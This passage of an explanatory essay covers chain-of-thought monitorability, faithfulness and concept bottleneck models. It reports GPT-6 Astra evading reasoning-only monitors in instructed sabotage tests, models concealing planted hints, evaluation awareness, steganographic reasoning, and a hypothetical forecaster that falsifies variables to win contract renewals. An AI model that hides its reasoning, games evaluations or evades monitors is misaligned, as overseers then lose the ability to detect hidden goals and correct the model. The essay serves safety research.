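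That capability has also grown. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to reason in the response. The no-CoT time horizon is the length of task a model can handle without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes people. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that this horizon may have increased about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to let users switch reasoning off, but a model that can do more without written reasoning will have more opportunities to leave things out of its chain of thought.

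The monitorability scores also fell. OpenAI repeated its evaluations without giving Astra any incentive to hide. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, and so did monitors that also saw the actions. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, in some tests because Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them.

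Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed once their chains of thought were longer and of similar length. We would expect this if Astra could still write informative reasoning but wrote less of it. In two tests, however, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains of thought were long. One involved health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion, and the other involved destructive actions. The added opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion, and asking for longer reasoning wouldn't solve that problem.

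When OpenAI instructed Astra to escape detection in sabotage tests, Astra evaded monitors that had access only to the chain of thought more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. However, a specialised monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of Astra's attempts.

One part of the necessity argument still seems to hold. OpenAI found that if a task required reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to conceal that reasoning in unrelated text. It therefore expects evasion to be largely limited to misbehaviour that is easy enough to carry out without a chain of thought. There is dispute over how firmly OpenAI can claim that Astra is unable to hide its reasoning this way. In the card's detailed discussion, OpenAI says its evaluations indicate that Astra can't do such steganographic reasoning, but in its *Safety overview* (2026) it says only that it has seen no evidence of it. *GPT 6 Astra the system card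 alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the stronger claim among several that it considers unjustified. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Even if OpenAI is right, more kinds of misbehaviour become possible without written reasoning as no-CoT capability grows.

### Why the text became less informative

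OpenAI ruled out some explanations for the rise in controllability with more confidence than others. It is fairly confident that training did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent. Such grading is the pressure most likely to teach a model to write harmless-looking text. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't account for the rise. It found that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the trend in March, and that the increase correlated with growth in no-CoT capability.

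In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study published on 10 November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked into the causes more systematically. They traced no-CoT capability to some changes in architecture and better base models. (A base model is what pretraining produces, before later training turns it into a reasoning model.) Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues expect the two trends together to make chain-of-thought monitoring harder as developers scale up their models.

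They also warn that no-CoT capability and controllability are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading a monitor. Similarly, perfect control over the lettering in the particle example didn't hide anything.

The link to base models is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the company's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms,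 as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent, and then to at least 45 per cent.

These gains look small, but some tokens are very hard to predict. If a document gives a sum followed immediately by its answer, the model can predict the answer only by recalling it or working it out in one pass. Pretraining on such text therefore directly rewards working things out without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity are consistently more capable without a chain of thought. This is a correlation, and newer models differ in other ways too, but the mechanism makes a causal link plausible. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 was also the first model to make productive use of a chain of thought. Improvements in base models made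 written reasoning useful, and further improvements now let models do without some of it.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Recurrent depth, a change in architecture, would directly weaken necessity. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its internal state through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example looped through its whole stack six times, it could finish all 600 steps without writing any intermediate text. A developer could get the same depth with 600 separate layers, but looping adds no parameters, so it is an attractive way to make a model more capable.

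In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that increases capability while concealing reasoning, and draganover identifies the reported technique as looping. According to Infobae, Pachocki called the report "confused" but gave no details and didn't deny that the model used greater depth. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that the technique could make monitoring difficult or impossible. OpenAI promised additional CoT monitoring on the day the report appeared, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Extra monitoring can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote, though it might catch more of what the model does write.

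OpenAI's denial in the system card doesn't settle this, because it concerns controllability, whereas Wang and colleagues connect architecture to no-CoT capability. Both could be true, since greater depth might let a model do more before it writes without giving it more control over what it writes. Without a description of Astra's design, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change is due to looping. Marcus's stronger claim doesn't follow from the mechanism, because a looped model might still write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and some problems would still be too long for it to solve without writing.

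If capability alone explains the decline, every sufficiently good model will be hard to monitor, but if design choices contribute, developers could choose differently and accept a somewhat weaker or slower model. The evidence so far suggests that both contribute. Better base models raise no-CoT capability whatever the architecture, but Inc. Russia's account of the November study also lists architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation among the causes. The system card also suggests that design choices matter, since much of Astra's gap closed when it wrote more. Developers could probably recover some of the lost monitorability by having models reason at greater length.

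### After Astra

OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated. He accepts that monitors can still catch some sabotage attempts if they see both the reasoning and the actions, but expects that CoT monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. *Astra is hard to monitor* had already predicted that CoT monitoring would very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. OpenAI had said in September that it would not accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on perplexity limits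 that none of them would cross until monitoring reached a milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitors.

Some evidence suggests that training can strengthen propensity. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This is measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an output is equally likely to be yes or no and the chain of thought settles which, the mutual information is one bit. The method needs no monitor, so it avoids training the model to satisfy one. The paper tests it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, one through compression and another through training against a monitor, and reports that monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage,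 monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses.

However, a chain of thought can predict the output perfectly without revealing the motive. This kind of training may encourage a model to write down more of its reasoning, but it doesn't reduce how much the model can do without writing.

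## Can a prediction be made without the stated reasons?

A chain of thought can be long and readable but still wrong about why the model gave its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. Researchers often test faithfulness by introducing a cause they control and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

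In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on reasoning models. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard tests of academic knowledge. One type said that an expert favoured a certain answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it before. A third marked the answer with a visual pattern. The rest put the answer in the question's metadata, in code for grading the test, or in information that someone had supposedly obtained without permission.

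Researchers infer that a model used a hint by comparing its answers to the same question with and without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they count the hint as the cause and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make models rely on hints more often. The models learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

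Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the rate at which they disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. DeepSeek R1 disclosed it 74.8 per cent of the time, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

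The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and found disclosure rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. The strictest classifier required the chain of thought to depend on the hint, not just mention it. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little unless the same classifier scored both.

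Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. The models acknowledged unauthorised information 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer models Young tested, acknowledged hints about the grading system 96.4 per cent of the time, but an expert's opinion only 24.2 per cent. We therefore can't assume that the disclosure rate for one kind of influence applies to a hidden goal.

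### Answers that come before the reasoning

A planted hint can show that the stated reasons are incomplete, but it can't show when the model arrived at its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They gave five small chat models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) at the final colon.

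For each task, they used 500 examples to average the activations that came before a "yes" and those that came before a "no". They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, then scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed along it. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

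The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks. It was lowest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where writing out the reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most. This fits the argument from necessity, since a model that has to work out its answer in text can't have the full answer beforehand. On the other tasks, the text often made little difference to the answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20 per cent of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

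To test whether the activations determine the answer or only predict it, Cox and colleagues added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding an equally strong but unrelated direction.

Before steering, one model stated a true fact about the footballer Lionel Messi and answered correctly. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the answer that this claim would support. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. They use the term non-entailment for cases where the model states true premises but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

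Many of the steered chains of thought were incoherent. A judge model classified 47 of 200 sampled chains as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, but 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than by changing an earlier commitment. In the one reasoning model they tested, the answer was harder to read in advance on three of the four tasks, and steering had a negligible effect. The experiments are good evidence that small chat models often settle easy questions before they explain them, but much weaker evidence about models trained to reason at length.

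### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever it omits a hint. A chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. The model may still have used the reasons that the chain of thought does give.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. Other tests gave different results. When they deleted the chains that had failed, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. Another test makes a model unlearn one written step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the failed chains that this test could evaluate contained a step that affected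 the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for one model with 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that single chains are incomplete. However, if each sample independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

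1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89.

A monitor that reads one chain of thought would still miss the hint 87 per cent of the time. Extra samples barely helped the small models when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern. The results also depend on a judge model. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the deletion and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

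Their best argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two ways a hint can change an answer. The direct effect is how much the answer's probability changes when we add the hint but keep the old chain of thought. The indirect effect is how much it changes when we leave the hint out but substitute the chain of thought the model wrote with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 at first. If the hint alone raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If the new chain of thought alone raises it to 0.25, the indirect effect is 0.15.

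When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every task. Their chains of thought didn't mention the professor, but the hint still changed what they wrote, which in turn changed their answers. When the hint was in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting an influence doesn't by itself prove that the stated reasons had no effect. But a monitor looking for a hidden goal needs to detect the omitted influence. Suppose a language model does the power-line forecaster's job, and a pending contract renewal leads it to write that a storm front is strengthening. If it then computes its forecast from that sentence, the sentence is a real cause of the forecast, but reading it doesn't reveal the contract's influence.

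### Side paths around the variables

In a strict causal bottleneck, the direct effect is zero by design. The decoder receives only the variables, so nothing in the input can change the forecast while they stay the same:

weather readings → Storm → forecast

This rules out non-entailment. For example, the decoder can't return 0.15 when Storm is 0.20. The guarantee no longer holds if the design includes a side path, which is any route from input to prediction that bypasses the readable variables.

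Designers often add side paths to recover accuracy. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model that has no variable for scales may be unable to recognise a reptile. Designers can add a residual, a set of unlabeled numbers computed from the input, or replace each concept's single value with an embedding, a longer list of numbers that can carry more than the concept. With a residual, the power-line forecaster would look like this:

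weather readings → Storm → forecast

weather readings → residual → forecast

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a concept bottleneck model can recover with embeddings or a residual. The models had to identify 50 kinds of animal from photographs using only 9 of the 85 available concepts. A hard bottleneck was right 68.2 per cent of the time. Models with embeddings or a residual reached about 92 per cent, close to the 92.5 per cent of an unrestricted network. A simple classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2 per cent, so information outside the concepts must account for much of the improvement.

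In a test on birds with 22 concepts, the residual could also make the concepts nearly irrelevant. When Marcou and colleagues gave the model 500 residual variables and no special training, correcting its concepts barely changed its accuracy. Its concept predictions were about as accurate as those of the other versions, so checking only those predictions would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers added a training penalty for any wrong answer the model gave after all its concepts had been corrected, it responded to corrections again, even with the large residual.

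A model may use a side path that it doesn't need. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, trained models to add two handwritten digits. The identities of the digits are enough to get the sum, but models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side path. Very simple decoders needed the side path because they couldn't compute the answer from the concepts alone. For example, a decoder that adds up weighted concepts can't represent "exactly one of these two is true", but the side path can supply that result. Making the links easier to read can therefore make a model rely more on the side path, which nobody can interpret.

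Debot and Marra measure this reliance by disconnecting the residual from the current input and giving it typical values. Their score is the share of cases in which the model's yes-or-no prediction stays the same. Suppose the power-line forecaster's residual is zero on 990 days but adds 0.05 to the forecast on the ten days when the contract is due for renewal. On a day when Storm is honestly 0.20, this raises the forecast from 0.10 to 0.15. If "yes" means a forecast of at least 0.5, both forecasts count as "no", so the score could be 100 per cent. If "yes" means at least 0.15, the operator's threshold for renewal, and the model's other predictions stay the same, the score is 99 per cent. An investigator would have to choose the right threshold and look at the ten exceptions.

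Another test is to set the concepts to wrong values. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) applies this test to models whose concepts should be sufficient for the task. If accuracy stays well above chance, the model must be using the residual to make its predictions. Correcting the concepts is a weaker test, because a model can become more accurate after corrections and still get a lot of information from the residual.

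Espinosa Zarlenga defends some of this extra information as benign, as long as the model remains accurate and responds properly when people correct its concepts. This standard is reasonable for a bird classifier, since an incomplete bottleneck without a side path would be less accurate and still couldn't fully explain the task. But it is too weak for detecting hidden goals, because a forecaster could pass both tests on average and still use its side path to win contract renewals. Debot and Marra instead penalise reliance on the side path during training. In a task that involved judging whether a face looks young, their penalty shifted most of the decoder's weight onto named concepts and reduced accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. Accuracy will fall more where the concepts are less adequate.

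A system that can answer directly, as Scientist AI can, has a side path for whole questions:

question → explanatory statements → answer

question → answer

If the system answers by the second, direct route and then produces statements by the first, the statements explain an answer that didn't depend on them. The two routes may well agree, especially if training rewards consistency between them, so a reader can't infer from agreement which one produced the answer. A designer could avoid this problem by disabling the direct route whenever someone intends to rely on the explanation.

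A causal model that someone has extracted from a finished predictor isn't on the path to the forecast at all:

weather readings → neural network → forecast

record of past forecasts → extracted storm model

Setting Storm to 1 in the extracted model changes that model's output but not the network's forecast. In mediation analysis terms, the indirect effect is zero. By contrast, even an unfaithful chain of thought usually has some chance of affecting the answer, because the language model reads its own text as it continues.

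### Variables chosen to fit a forecast

Removing every side path still leaves the encoder free to work backwards. If the encoder's internal computation settles on a forecast of 0.15, it can report the storm probability of 0.40 that produces it. The order of events inside the system is then

readings and renewal date → desired forecast → Storm → forecast

The decoder does calculate the forecast from Storm, so the reader is right about that last step. But the weather didn't produce the value of Storm. This is the bottleneck's equivalent of confabulation, and a fairly close parallel is the steered model whose output called Messi a basketball player. However, Cox and colleagues studied text and pushed the model towards its conclusion from outside, whereas a bottleneck's encoder would have to learn to confabulate in training.

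The bottleneck gives the reader one advantage over a chain of thought. A language model can leave the contract out of its reasoning, write only true sentences about the weather, and then give a forecast that those sentences don't support. If Storm still matches its label, the encoder can produce the same forecast only by reporting a false storm probability, which a reader can check.

How much this helps depends on how far the stated value has to be from the honest one. Moving Storm from 0.20 to 0.40 would probably attract attention. But on a day when the honest value is 0.35, which gives an honest forecast of 0.1375, the encoder can still reach the threshold by moving Storm to only 0.40, and competent forecasters often differ by five percentage points.

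Extra variables make the distortion easier to spread out. Suppose the model also has a variable for ice, and its forecast is

0.05 + 0.25 × Storm + 0.20 × Ice.

With Storm at 0.20 and no chance of ice, the honest forecast is again 0.10. The encoder could reach 0.15 by reporting 0.30 for Storm and 0.125 for Ice. Both errors are smaller than the 0.20 error from reporting 0.40 for Storm, so a reader who checks each variable separately against a generous margin of error might accept both values.

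## Do the variables keep their meaning during training?

A variable can stop meaning what its label suggests even when the system has no hidden goal. Suppose that both ice and storms bring down power lines, but the forecaster's bottleneck has no variable for ice. Its forecasts would be more accurate if Storm rose a little on icy days. If training produced an encoder that did this, the diagram would look the same, with the variable still labeled Storm. This is an example of semantic drift, in which training changes what a variable tracks but not its label. How far a variable drifts depends largely on how designers train the encoder and the decoder.

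### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, all of which need examples that people have labeled with the true value of each concept, C, and the outcome, Y.

In independent training, the encoder learns to reproduce the human labels, and the decoder separately learns to predict the outcome from those labels. When the model is in use, the decoder instead receives the encoder's estimates, which are noisier than the labels it learned from. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but this mismatch tends to make the model less accurate.

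In sequential training, the encoder learns from the labels first. It then stays fixed while the decoder learns from the encoder's estimates. The decoder can adapt to the encoder's usual mistakes, but the outcome never influences the encoder.

In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

prediction loss + λ × concept loss.

The prediction loss measures how far the decoder's output, g(f(X)), is from Y, and the concept loss measures how far the encoder's output, f(X), is from C. The number λ is the weight on the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and training no longer pushes f(X) to match the concept labels. Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the opposite extreme, where λ is very large.

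Training moves each variable in whatever direction reduces the total loss. For a variable z, that direction depends on the slope

d(prediction loss)/dz + λ × d(concept loss)/dz.

The first term depends only on whether changing z would improve the prediction. If raising Storm on icy days makes the forecasts more accurate, this term pushes Storm up on those days, and only the second term counteracts it.

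Take an icy day on which the honest probability of a storm is 0.20 but the line fails 15 per cent of the time. The decoder still computes 0.05 + 0.25z. If both losses are squared errors, the part of the joint loss that z can affect is

(0.15 − 0.05 − 0.25z)² + λ(z − 0.20)²,

which is smallest at

z = (0.025 + 0.20λ) / (0.0625 + λ).

With λ = 1, Storm settles at 0.21, close to the honest value. With λ = 0.01 it settles at 0.37, and with λ = 0 it reaches 0.40, which makes the forecast exactly right. A forecaster trying to win a contract renewal would also report 0.40. A reader who found Storm at 0.40 would know something was wrong with it, but couldn't tell from the number whether the cause was ice or the contract.

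Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate predictions while keeping the concepts accurate. They used 1 for the knee x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, though these values can't be compared with those in the toy example because the losses have different scales. Joint training misclassified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with about 24 per cent for the other two methods. It also got 3.1 per cent of the individual concepts wrong, compared with 3.4 per cent for the other two. Koh and colleagues say an advantage of joint training is that it lets a model refine its version of the concepts. But checking only whether the concepts are accurate may not distinguish refinement from drift, so other researchers looked for additional information in the variables.

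### One concept that did the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) trained models to grade knee x-rays through a bottleneck with only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. If the variable carries only the information its label describes, the bottleneck model shouldn't do much better than the oracle.

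The table gives the error in the predicted grade for two of the ten concepts, and for all ten together. Lower is better.

| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly, but the joint model's value for it did so nearly as well as all ten variables together. The variable must have carried information about the arthritis that its label doesn't cover, a problem called leakage. The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the oracle, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice.

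Joint training doesn't always have this effect. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared joint and sequential bottlenecks in agents that learn together by reinforcement learning, and found no sign that the joint version's performance came from "hacking" its concept estimates.

Even with independent training, a variable may not measure the feature it is named after. Margeloiu and colleagues used a method that highlights the parts of a photograph that most affect the model's prediction of a concept. For "wing pattern", it highlighted the whole bird, even in the independent model. They caution that such methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, but the labels could also explain the result. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. An encoder could therefore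 get the wing label right by recognising the species and predicting its usual wings. The variable would then be accurate on this dataset but wrong for a crow with unusual wings.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage occurs even with sequential training, where the outcome doesn't influence the encoder. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the training and test images. The correct value of both concepts was then always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd, so without leakage the model should have been right half the time. It was right 69 per cent of the time.

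The model could do this because its concepts were soft. The encoder gave a probability that each image was a four, and although none of them was, some looked more like a four than others. For example, a nine with an open top might get a slightly higher probability than a zero. These small differences preserved much of the variation among the images, and the decoder learned to use them even though the encoder had never received any information about odd and even numbers.

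In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a different decoder. The decoder was right 67.3 per cent of the time with soft concepts and 50.5 per cent when they rounded every probability to yes or no, so the extra information was evidently in the probabilities.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing, as ice is from the power-line model. They generated data from three independent quantities and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. The signs of two quantities determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third. A model given the true signs of only two should therefore have an AUC of 0.875, and an ordinary network given those signs did. A jointly trained bottleneck with variables for the same two signs reached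 0.999. It had encoded information about the third sign in the two labeled variables, either of which could predict that sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabeled variable to represent the missing sign. It didn't do so reliably, and in some runs it carried information about the two signs that already had variables. Adding an unlabeled variable therefore doesn't ensure that it will represent the missing consideration.

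### Rules that the wrong concepts can satisfy

These experiments had human labels for most of the variables. A neuro-symbolic model, which joins a neural encoder to a decoder made of logical rules, often has no such labels. Its developers write the rules and train the encoder only on the final answers. A causal bottleneck would be in the same position if experts had specified its links but nobody had labeled its variables.

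One might expect the rules to force the right meanings on the variables. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, explain why they often don't. A reasoning shortcut is a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible, and obeys every rule, but doesn't match the real concepts. In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and may otherwise go. Suppose the encoder learns the following values:

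| What is on the road | Pedestrian | Red light | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | go |
| Red light only | 0 | 1 | stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 1 | stop |
| Both | 0 | 1 | stop |

Every action is correct and follows from the rule. But "Red light" now means "something to stop for", and "Pedestrian" means nothing. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the table already covers every situation.

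The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses these concepts in an ambulance, which is allowed to run a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is present. When a pedestrian is on the road, the encoder outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on.

Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts. In the car example, the encoder has to output "neither" when the road is clear, because only that output leads to "go". In each of the other three situations, it can output any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, of which 26 are shortcuts.

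They also measured how often models learn a shortcut in real training. They used three neuro-symbolic methods on two small tasks: checking whether three binary digits have an odd sum, and adding two handwritten digits. The training data contained every possible combination. Among models that had learned their task almost perfectly, all of those trained on the first task had learned a shortcut. On the second task, 82.9 to 100 per cent had, depending on the method.

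The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers forced each variable to depend only on its own real-world counterpart, which they call disentanglement. In the car example this would rule out all 26, since a pedestrian alone has to stop the car and only the Pedestrian variable could respond. But this remedy failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of handwritten digits. One disentangled method scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. (The score is F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

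A causal bottleneck can have the same problem. If the forecast is 0.05 + 0.25 × Storm + 0.20 × Ice, then a storm probability of 0.20 with no ice gives the same forecast as an ice probability of 0.25 with no storm. Training a system only on line failures may not reward it for putting the storm probability in the variable called Storm.

Checking the rules doesn't reveal whether the variables have kept their meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a formal proof that a car always stops when Pedestrian is 1 would be worth little if Pedestrian doesn't track pedestrians. It is also hard to find out whether a set of rules permits shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that this problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can solve it efficiently for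 every large set of rules.

### Measuring what a variable carries

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information that soft concepts give about the target when we already know the hard, yes-or-no concepts. In symbols, with Ĉ for the soft concepts,

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y, in bits. In the odd-or-even experiment, the true concepts are always "no" and the target is equally likely to be odd or even, so H(Y | C) is 1 bit. A model that is right 69 per cent of the time must have reduced this to 0.89 bits or less. The leakage is therefore at least 0.11 bits, although the concepts should have carried nothing.

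The quantity is hard to calculate in a larger model, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate it with decision trees. They build a tree that sorts cases by their hard concepts, then check whether the probabilities can split any of the final groups further. A useful split is evidence of leakage and shows which cases it occurs in, so an investigator could learn, for instance, that Storm carries extra information only in winter.

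Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage with a different score. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the target. They then train two simple classifiers to predict the target from the first concept, one using its true values and the other using the model's values, and repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on. Whenever the classifier using the model's values has the higher F1, the gap counts as leakage. The score is the average gap divided by the largest average gap possible.

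With two concepts, for example, the true values might give F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model's values might give 0.7 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. Since the F1 scores from the true values average 0.7, the largest possible average gap is 0.3, so the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33.

Debole and colleagues used this score to test whether models that match images with text can replace human labelers. On a task about celebrity photographs, a bottleneck trained on human labels scored 0.41 for leakage. Four bottlenecks that relied on image-and-text models scored 0.42 to 0.99, although all predicted the target at least as well. The results on the birds show that a low leakage score doesn't mean the labels are right. There, all four leaked less than the bottleneck trained on human labels, and one identified species almost as well, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.69, but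 its concepts matched the true ones far less closely (0.25 against 0.91 on the study's measure of concept accuracy).

Both measures have a more serious gap for finding hidden goals, because they count only information about the target. Leaving repairs aside, a pending contract renewal doesn't help predict whether the power line will fail, so an encoder that raised Storm whenever the contract was due for renewal would add nothing to either score. To catch this, an investigator would have to suspect the contract first and then measure how much information Storm carries about it.

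### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for drift is to fix the encoder before training the decoder. This lowered accuracy on the birds by about four percentage points. On the x-rays, the sequential model's error was the same as the joint model's, probably because the ten clinical concepts cover arthritis well. When the concepts are adequate, there is less reason for a variable to carry other information.

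Rounding to yes or no removes the information in the probabilities, which a storm forecaster needs. Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve the uncertainty without the leakage. They ran the encoder many times with random parts of the network switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded answers. If a fifth of the runs returned "storm", the value for storm would be 0.20. On the odd-or-even test, this method was right 50.2 per cent of the time, close to chance, as it should be. On an artificial task where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer, it was right 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent for plain rounding. On a similar task with less uncertainty, it was right only 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for ordinary soft concepts.

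Lockhart and colleagues believe rounding prevents leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture more about the images than expected. They also tested a method that removes correlations between concepts, but it failed too, because two uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

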